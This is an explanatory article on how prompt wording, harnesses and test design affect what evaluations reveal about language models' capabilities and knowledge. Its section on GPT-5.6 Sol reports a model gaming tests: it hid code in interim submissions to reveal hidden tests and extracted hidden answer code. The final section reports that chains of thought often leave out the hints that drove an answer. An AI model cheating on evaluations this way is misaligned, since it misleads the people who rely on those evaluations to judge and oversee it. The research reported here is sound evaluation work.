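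The team had also run each original prompt 20 times to compare the effect of rewording with ordinary variation between runs. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models' scores changed more with rewording than with repetition. The difference was less clear in the other two tests. Each test had only two or three original prompts, so these results are weak evidence about alignment evaluations in general. Repeating the original prompt is still a useful check, which Romanou and colleagues did not have because they used single runs.

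### Reporting results over many wordings

A benchmark score may be based on thousands of questions but only one prompt template, and adding more questions does not reduce the error from that choice of wording. A failure under one wording is also weak evidence that a model cannot do the task. Testers can choose several wordings before they see any results, then report the average or median score and the standard deviation across wordings. Seleznyov and colleagues also report the gap between the best and worst formats, which tends to grow as testers try more wordings. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 2.1 standard deviations for four wordings and 3.3 for twelve, so readers need to know the number of wordings to interpret it.

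A model's worst score across prompts is useful to know when users will write their own. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, 45 points lower than with its best. The average would not have shown how low the score could fall.

To compare two models, testers should give both the same wordings and look at the difference under each. Suppose one model scores 76, 80 and 84 under three wordings, and another scores 74, 78 and 82. Each varies by eight points, but the first is two points ahead every time. Comparing results across wordings can also show whether a finding depends on its original wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, compares 262 prompts with paraphrases, gives a 95% confidence interval for each change, and finds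 no reliable shift in the four models it checks. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that results in a sycophancy test varied 2.1 times as much between experimental conditions as between paraphrases of the same condition, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the differences between conditions.

Someone who needs one answer rather than a score can ask the question in several formats and take the most common reply. When Seleznyov and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, the gap between the best and worst results shrank in 19 of 20 cases. For GPT-4.1 the average gap fell from 3.2 points to 1.8, though each answer required several queries.

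## Are there tasks that no prompt can get from a given model?

The claim that a language model can do arbitrary tasks, given the right prompt, is false if "arbitrary" means "every possible". Counting shows this. Suppose a task assigns one correct output token to each possible input token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V such tasks. If the model always gives its most likely token, each prompt fixes the output for every input, so each prompt can produce at most one of these tasks. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that there are only V prompts of one token. There are Vⁿ prompts of n tokens, so n would have to be at least V to cover every task. For LLaMA, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that means prompts of at least 32,000 tokens, long enough to list every answer.

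Most of these tasks are random tables that nobody needs. Useful tasks usually follow a rule that someone could write down in much less space than a table, and the count doesn't show that prompts can't get those tasks from the model.

### A transformer that can run any program

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is a transformer with fixed parameters that can be prompted to compute any computable function, meaning anything a computer program could calculate with enough time and memory. Each function has its own prompt, which works for every input.

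The prompt is a program for a simple imaginary machine with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell contains, or halt. For example, this program reverses a single digit (leaving aside how the construction encodes its inputs):

```
0: if the cell contains 1, go to line 3
1: write 1
2: halt
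3: write 0
4: halt
```

The transformer runs the program by writing down each step. If the cell contains 1, it writes that the condition on line 0 holds, then "write 0", then "halt", then the answer. This record is its only memory, so to read a cell, it uses attention to work out its place on the tape from the recorded moves, then looks up what it last wrote there. The construction needs only 23 different tokens. It is also fairly efficient. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, takes the transformer at most a constant multiple of t × log t written steps.

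The theorem has little bearing on trained models. Qiu and colleagues chose the parameters by hand so that the network would execute instructions, and training on text may produce nothing similar. They also assumed exact arithmetic, attention that goes entirely to the best match, and unlimited room for the written steps. A model with a context window of 100,000 tokens would run out of room after 100,000 steps at most. Other transformers may respond to prompts much less and, in the extreme case, a network whose parameters are all zero gives the same output after every prompt.

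### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on prompts made of ordinary tokens in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. If the prompt's length grows no faster than a fixed power of the answers' length, then for some sets of questions no transformer can be prompted to produce every possible set of answers with high enough probability.

The proof relies on the question losing influence as the prompt gets longer. Attention spreads its weight over the whole context, so the effect of changing the question shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the prompt's length. With a long enough prompt, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. If N such questions have N different answers, the average probability the model gives to the correct answer can hardly exceed 1/N.

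This does not contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem, which is about one specially built transformer. Yu and colleagues also score only the answer, while Qiu and colleagues let their transformer write its working first and then extract the answer from it.

The length at which a prompt becomes too long depends on the network, and the proof gives no figure for real models. Gemini's results on many tasks kept improving as the prompt grew to hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. A prompt can also be too short, since getting an arbitrary string of L tokens from a model requires a prompt of about L tokens, because there are fewer short prompts than long strings.

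### What a learned prefix can change

Developers who have access to a model's parameters can create prompts that contain no words. In soft prompting, they put extra vectors before the input tokens' embeddings and train only those vectors. In prefix-tuning, they add trained vectors at every layer. A soft prompt can exactly reproduce any text prompt, and a prefix can exactly reproduce any soft prompt, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to text prompts.

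Petrov and colleagues found such a limit in the attention formula. Suppose a head gives three input tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. In general,

new weight on token j = (1 − a) × old weight on token j

where a is the share of attention that the prefix takes. The ratio between the input tokens stays at 6 to 3 to 1 whatever the prefix contains. The prefix can only add something to the head's output, in a direction that doesn't depend on the input if the prefix is a single vector. Fine-tuning can change the ratio itself.

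To test whether this matters, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple tasks with sequences of digits, then trained prefixes for other tasks. The last two rows of the table come from a deeper network.

| Tasks in pre-training | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort ascending, sort descending, add 1, add 2 | Sort in descending order | 90% |
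| The same four | Sort ascending, then add 1 | 93% |
| The same four | Replace each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

After fine-tuning, the first network reached 85% accuracy on descending order, so it could learn the task. But it had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it attend to the largest first. The other results suggest that a prefix can select a skill learned in pre-training or combine two such skills, but can't create one that needs a new pattern of attention.

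The proof covers attention within one layer. In a deeper network, a prefix changes the first layer's output and so can change what the next layer attends to, though Petrov and colleagues argue that this is less flexible than fine-tuning. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably altered attention patterns in large language models but still performed badly, and concludes that fixed attention is not the cause. Part of the change in attention may just be the prefix taking attention away from the input, which the formula allows. But the small sorting networks are weak evidence about what limits a large model.

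Other theorems appear to imply the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, object that results of this kind depend on particular parameters, which training may never find. They prove that for almost any one-layer network with random parameters, and any smooth enough function, some soft prompt makes the network approximate the function.

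An untrained network can do this because the soft prompt does most of the work. Each of its vectors stores one sample of the function, an input xᵢ with its output yᵢ, and attention computes a weighted average of the stored outputs:

prediction for x = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is large when x is close to xᵢ, so nearby samples count most. The prompt is in effect a table of values, and the network interpolates between them. The table needed grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. For the smoothest functions in Hsu and Lai's theorem, reducing the error bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors if the inputs vary along one dimension, and about a million times as many if they vary along ten. The vectors need not match any real token, so a user who can only type text may be unable to supply them.

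### Answering at once and writing out the steps

A network can also fail because it has too little computation for the task. Suppose five books, A to E, stand on a shelf, and someone swaps the books in certain positions:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

A model that must give the final order immediately has to combine all the swaps in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. With only two books, it would need to know only whether the number of swaps was odd, and it could in principle count them in parallel. With five books, the order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap before the first gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E. No one knows how to combine an unlimited list of such swaps in a fixed number of parallel stages.

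William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that, in one pass, any transformer with limited-precision arithmetic can solve only problems that can be solved by a circuit of fixed depth whose gates can count their inputs. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot track five books through lists of any length, though no one has proved it. Rewording the prompt would not help, because it doesn't add layers. A network may still handle short lists, and a deeper network may handle longer ones.

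Qiu and colleagues cite a stricter limit from Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers cannot tell odd counts from even ones without written steps. This would rule out even the two-book case, but the proof relies on more restrictive assumptions about attention than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

Writing out the steps removes the difficulty, because if the model writes the order of the books after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the latest order. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve tracking problems like this one with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

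These results are about what a model could do with some set of parameters. A trained model also makes mistakes, and even rare ones add up over a long list of swaps, as they do over a series of maths problems.

Chain-of-thought prompting may also work for reasons other than extra computation. Jiao and colleagues argue that Feng and colleagues' 2023 explanation, based on computational depth, leaves out the model's uncertainty about which task to do. They propose that worked steps mainly show the model how to split a problem into smaller tasks it learned in pre-training. Both explanations could apply to the bookshelf problem, because the model needs many passes to track the books and also needs some indication that it should write the order after each swap.

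### Tasks and answers that are rare in the training text

Pre-training can limit what a prompt can achieve, even when the task needs little computation. In an example from *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network learns to predict flips of coins whose bias is equally likely to take any value. The new task is to predict flips of a coin that is one of two known types. The paper finds that no prompt, ordinary or soft, can adapt the network perfectly to this task, though soft prompts help.

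Suppose one type lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and the two are equally common. After ten heads in a row, the coin is almost certainly of the second type, so the chance of another head is 0.80. The network doesn't know that a bias above 0.80 is impossible. After h heads in n flips, its best prediction from its training is (h + 1) / (n + 2), which gives 11/12, or 0.92. A user could add made-up flips to the prompt to make the network more cautious:

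| | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability of another head | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Network without a prompt | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Network with three heads and three tails in the prompt | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Adding made-up flips brings the prediction after ten heads close to the correct value but makes the prediction after a single head inaccurate. No number of made-up flips makes both predictions right. Further training could change how the network updates its predictions, which is why the paper calls fine-tuning more flexible.

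Language models show a related effect with text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a shift cipher, where each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. With a shift of one, for example, "dbu" decodes to "cat". The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely.

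One would expect this if the model decodes the letters with some uncertainty and relies on its knowledge of text for the rest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the letters favour the correct but odd word by 20 to 1, while ordinary text favours a more common word by 1,000 to 1. The model would then favour the common word by 50 to 1. A person reading smudged handwriting makes the same kind of mistake. Relying on context in this way is usually sensible, but it fails when the letters alone should determine the answer.

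In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests with OpenAI's o1, which, unlike GPT-4, was trained to reason at length. o1 did much better than GPT-4, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones, and used fewer reasoning tokens for the likely ones.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on familiar tasks with changed rules. One task was addition in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 25 + 36 = 62, because 5 + 6 is one nine and two left over. The models did substantially worse than under the usual rules, although often better than chance. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rules.

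The models had therefore learned procedures that were partly tied to the usual version of each task. The scores don't rule out a prompt that could get base-9 addition from these models, and they are not a guide to models from 2026. Base-9 addition takes only a few steps, which a reasoning model can write out and check. A model with a programming tool can also use it to do the conversion.

### How much the harness contributes

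Apparent limits can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. On September 3, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

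The scores since March come mostly from different models, so their rise does not show that a better prompt would have helped the March models. The two September scores are more relevant because they come from the same model. Someone who saw only the standard result might have concluded that Astra couldn't solve more than a third of what the test measures. Changing the software around it closed nearly all of the gap.

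Whether this counts as prompting depends on what the harness does. If it only selects which earlier moves and notes to keep in the context window, it is selecting the model's prompts, and the model was capable of solving the puzzles when given suitable ones. If it also keeps records outside the window or does calculations itself, part of the success is due to the harness. Qiu and colleagues' construction similarly depends on more than the transformer. Their transformer can compute anything only because it has access to an unlimited written record, and it could do very little without one.

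Anyone reporting a benchmark score therefore needs to name both the model and the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation uses its standard harness to compare models on equal terms. A company choosing a system to buy may care more about the best result it can get from a model with any harness.

### Four reasons for a failure

Suppose a model is given 500 swaps of books on the bookshelf and gives the wrong final order. It may have lacked information. If the prompt leaves out the starting order, the user can fix this by adding a line that states it, whereas rewording the instruction won't help. If the user doesn't have the missing information either, such as a warehouse's stock today, the model needs a tool to look it up.

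The model may have failed because it had too little computation. If it had to reply with only the final order, it should be allowed to write out the steps or use a tool that can run a program. When the reply must be immediate, the lack of computation can be a limit that no prompt removes.

The task may depend on something the model never learned. A few demonstrations may be enough to explain a private notation for the swaps, but a model that often makes mistakes in applying even one swap may need fine-tuning. Petrov and colleagues' sorting network is the clearest case, since fine-tuning taught it a task that no prefix could.

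Finally, the right prompt may exist without anyone having found it. The model might succeed if someone told it to number the positions and rewrite the whole shelf after each swap. Testers cannot try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. This means that a proposed prompt is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The proof uses transformers built to encode logic puzzles, so searching for prompts may be easier with real models.

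A search can also find a prompt that works only on the questions used to find it. Yu and colleagues show that the number of test questions has to grow in proportion to the length of the prompt to rule this out for every possible model and task. In practice, testers can set aside some questions during the search and try the finished prompt on those.

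## What do a model's answers show about what it can do and what it knows?

A model's answers are imperfect evidence of what it can do. A tester who tries fifty prompts and gets only wrong answers may have missed a prompt that works. If one of the fifty gets a right answer, the model may have reproduced it from its training text. How good the evidence is depends partly on what "can" means.

### What counts as a capability

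In 2021 the OpenAI team that built Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on code, described a simple case in which a model performed below its ability. When a prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex continued it with worse code than it wrote after correct code. It could write the better code, but worse code was a more likely continuation of the buggy prompt. The team counted a model as capable of a task if someone could get it to do the task with a better prompt, or by fine-tuning it on much less data than pre-training had used.

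The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability more exactly. In their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of questions whenever it "tries" to. The background conditions include the prompt template, the temperature and the harness. A model "tries" to add, in their sense, if adding is the best explanation of its output. This does not imply any intention.

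Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model may only be repeating the number it was given. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part test. The tester first changes something that matters to the sum, such as replacing 23 with 24. A model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is repeating will still answer 57. The tester then changes something that doesn't matter, such as replacing "+" with "plus", and the answer should stay the same. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail this second part.

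The tester discards outputs that fail either part of the test and measures how often the rest are correct. The rest can still include wrong answers, such as 51 for 23 + 38 from a model that always forgets to carry. That model's answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would count as trying to add and failing. Testers must choose the test in advance, because otherwise they could excuse any failure by deciding that the model had not tried.

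A model also has to succeed at a task reliably to count as able to do it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. With enough luck, it could write a correct answer for any task, but nobody would conclude that it could do the task.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by a model's average performance over many questions and prompts. The capability is present if the average is well above a baseline and stays there when the wording changes slightly. Suppose a model scores 95% with one template and 20% with each of nine others, for an average of 27.5%. Harding and Sharadin could credit it with the ability because of the one good template. With a baseline of 50%, *The Master Key Hypothesis* would instead call the ability latent, since a prompt can bring it out, and it reserves "absent" for abilities that require training. A developer worried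 about misuse should look at the best template, because a determined user will search for it, while a customer whose staff write their own prompts should care more about the average.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a particular problem. Below the first, which is very low, success is practically impossible. Above the second, the model solves the problem reliably. A base model that succeeds on 2% of its attempts could fall between the two, in which case there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it "can" solve the problem.

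What a score shows also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the network and treat the software around it, the harness, as a background condition, but they allow that very complex software may create a new model. If the harness is a background condition, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 describe one model under two conditions, and the higher score is the better guide to its capability. If the harness is part of the model, the scores belong to two different systems.

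### How much a failure shows

Early users of GPT-3 had a rule of thumb that samples can prove a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. The rule follows from Harding and Sharadin's definition. Finding one set of conditions under which a model reliably succeeds at a task is enough to show that it can do the task, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every set of conditions.

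Sampling settings can hide an answer. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token at each step, which does not always produce the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives one opening token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after the first token and 0.9 after the second. The software picks the first token and produces an answer with a total probability of 0.15 instead of one with 0.36, and repeating the query would give the same result.

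A participant in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that some widely shared examples of GPT-3's errors had come about in this way. The participant claimed, without giving data, that drawing several answers and ranking them could be right almost every time in such cases. The gain was much smaller in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which tested three later models on factual questions. Taking the likeliest token at each step gave 21.2% correct answers on average, and choosing the answer with the highest total probability from a thousand samples gave 22.3%.

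Repeated failures put an upper limit on a model's likely success rate under the same conditions. If a model has probability p of success on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 / n. After 300 failures in a row, a tester can be fairly confident that p is below about 1%, but only for that prompt and those settings.

A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that the error may come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or a program that misread the reply. It recommends grouping similar questions and looking for consistent weaknesses. For example, if a model fails on most long subtractions but few short ones, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

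### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

Some failures occur because a question tests more than its author intended. Linguists who want to know whether a model has learned English grammar can ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. To answer well, the model must have learned the grammar and also be able to report a judgement about it. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether having to report a judgement affects how well models do.

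In one example, the direct method gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares its probabilities for "are" and "is" as the next word. The alternative is to tell the model that these words begin a sentence, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare its probabilities for the same two words. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two methods would give identical results.

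Hu and Levy compared the methods on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose a plausible ending (such as "the arrow" or "the interview" after "The archer released"), judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Hu and Levy phrased the questions in three ways. The six models were three versions of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

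Reading the probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as prompting. The few exceptions included the two more advanced OpenAI models when they chose between plausible endings. The two methods agreed less as the task or the wording of the prompt moved further from predicting the next word. Models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when they saw both sentences together than one at a time.

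Hu and Levy conclude that a model's poor answers to questions about language do not show that it has failed to learn the rule being tested. They cite a study that inferred from GPT-3's prompted judgements of unusual sentences that it did not understand even common words. Hu and Levy's own prompts contained no demonstrations, which might have narrowed the gap between the models' answers and the probabilities they assign. They also left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users of one GPT-3.5 model look up the probability of any token they chose.

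### Test demands and smaller models

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem. A child may understand a story but fail a test about it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suspected that task demands would hinder weaker models more, just as they do younger children.

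They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On two tasks, they compared having the model write the answer with choosing the answer from a list by the probability the model gave it. In one task, the model had to continue patterns of digits. The other used trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting. On two other tasks, predicting words and judging grammar, they compared measuring the model's probabilities directly with asking it an explicit question, much as Hu and Levy had done.

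For most tasks, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods as a difference in log odds, where the log odds of an accuracy p are log(p / (1 − p)). With invented figures:

| | Accuracy with high demands | Accuracy with low demands | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 50% | 1.39 |
| Large model | 70% | 80% | 0.54 |

The gap shrank as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the trick questions, where larger models tended to prefer the tempting answer. The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, through ten stages of training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the less demanding method showed good performance earlier. Someone who used only the more demanding method could therefore conclude that an ability appeared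 later, or in a larger model, than it did.

Guessing could also explain the result for digit patterns. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the correct answer from a list but will almost never write it, so the least capable models should show a large gap through guessing alone. This explanation does not apply to the grammar result, where both methods involve choosing between two options, or to the word-prediction result, which compares probabilities without counting right answers.

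Choosing an answer from a list can also be harder than writing one. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better when they wrote their own answers, possibly because the listed options were deliberately misleading. So a test's demands depend on its details as well as its format.

Testers can sometimes find which part of a task a model struggles with by doing another part for it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares how models that process images perform ordinarily, when the tester supplies the correct results of earlier steps, and when the tester supplies false ones. In an invented example, a model is asked how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, and it answers correctly 40% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 95% when the prompt states both heights, the model can subtract and its problem is reading the chart.

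### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired person can make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the grammar. Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences could count as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance.

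The linguist Roni Katzir argues that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models, because their behaviour directly reflects their competence. A person who misreads a complicated sentence may get it right with more time, but a network computes the same distribution from the same prompt no matter how long one waits. This is true of a single pass through the network, but a different prompt can produce a better answer from the same parameters, and a model that writes out its steps gets more passes, which often corrects its mistakes.

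The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines should control the conditions for both. It would be unfair, for example, to give people instructions and practice questions but give the model only the test. Testers need only check whether a difference in conditions could explain the difference in scores, and they can do this without deciding where a model's competence lies.

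### Remembered answers and shortcuts

Correct answers can also mislead. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied how BERT decided whether one sentence followed from another. They found that BERT could have got much of its high score by following three simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote new examples where these rules gave the wrong answer, and BERT's accuracy fell.

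A model may also have seen the test questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Brown and colleagues tried to remove their benchmarks from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of the overlaps in, and retraining the model was too expensive. So they made a "clean" version of each benchmark by dropping every example that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text. They dropped a shorter example if all of it appeared there. For a quarter of the benchmarks, this removed more than half of the examples. GPT-3's scores on the clean versions were usually about the same as on the full benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, they flagged 29% of the examples, and the score on the rest was three points lower than on the full test.

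Overlap of this kind is only a rough sign of contamination. The check flagged more than 90% of the examples on three reading tests, but when Brown and colleagues inspected some of them, they found that the training text contained the passages but not the questions and answers. The check would also miss a paraphrased question. And the clean examples may happen to be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect or create a false one.

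Outsiders cannot run this check on a model whose developer withholds the training text, but they can test whether the model reproduces a benchmark, or write new questions. Kıcıman and colleagues ran the first kind of test in 2023 and found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems modelled on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. They did not release the full set, to keep it out of training data. Several families of models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well as on the old ones. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but the leading models' performance must have come mostly from an ability to solve such problems.

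Recalling an answer from training data is an ability, and sometimes it is the one a user wants, such as when someone asks for a capital city. A recalled answer misleads only when testers use it as evidence of how the model would do on questions that were not in its training data.

### Cheating and the three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also pass a test by breaking its rules. METR (2026) found this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had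 tested with the same harness.

METR normally counts these attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks. The result depends heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon could therefore fall below, at or above the length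 of this task.

If cheating on programming tasks counts as failure, the score measures how often the model completes them within the rules. This may underestimate its programming ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had found no loophole. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for programming when it has demonstrated skill at finding loopholes.

Leaving out the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which discards outputs that are not directed at the task. However, a model may be most likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve, and the remaining attempts would then make it look more capable than it is. METR had no attempts left for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why its confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when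 few outputs remain.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also believes that the wording of the task and of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

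### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Gekhman and colleagues asked whether a model can know a fact that its answers do not reveal. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For each question, they collect a set of possible answers, pair every correct one with every wrong one, and calculate

K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

K depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can use the model's activations. If an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

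One study tested post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1, used another language model to mark them, and added the reference answer if it was not among the samples.

They used three external scores. Two were the probability that the model would write the answer, with and without a correction for the answer's length. For the third, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the probability of "True". The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activations. They trained it on separate questions, chosen mostly because the model could already answer them, so the probe could not simply learn the facts in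 the test.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers, of which "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
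| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually have answered "BMW", but its activations contained enough information to rank both correct answers first.

Across all the questions, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although it appeared in none of the samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter definition that also required the reference answer to have a probability below 0.01 and the samples to contain no other correct answer.

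Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. Drawing more samples is a poor way to recover this knowledge, because the model hardly ever generates the missing reference answers.

The result is good evidence that the activations contain information the models do not use when they answer. Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. The probe has to recognise a correct answer it is given, which is easier than recalling one. Some of the perfect rankings may also be luck, especially for questions where the model kept giving the same few wrong answers. Whether the information counts as "hidden" depends on which external scores the researchers tried. Of these, the probability of "True" did best in every case and came fairly close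 to the probe for Llama, so a better question might reveal more. The study covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because larger ones needed too much computation.

### Explanations of how a model reached its answer

If a tester asks a model how it arrived at an answer, the model can write a plausible explanation without representing how it got the answer. A chain of thought has the same problem, although it comes before the answer and can affect it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. For instance, a model is probably unfaithful if it gives the same answer to two questions whose correct answers are opposite and supports each with a different argument.

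In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had suggested a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so someone who read only the chain of thought would usually have missed the reason for the answer.

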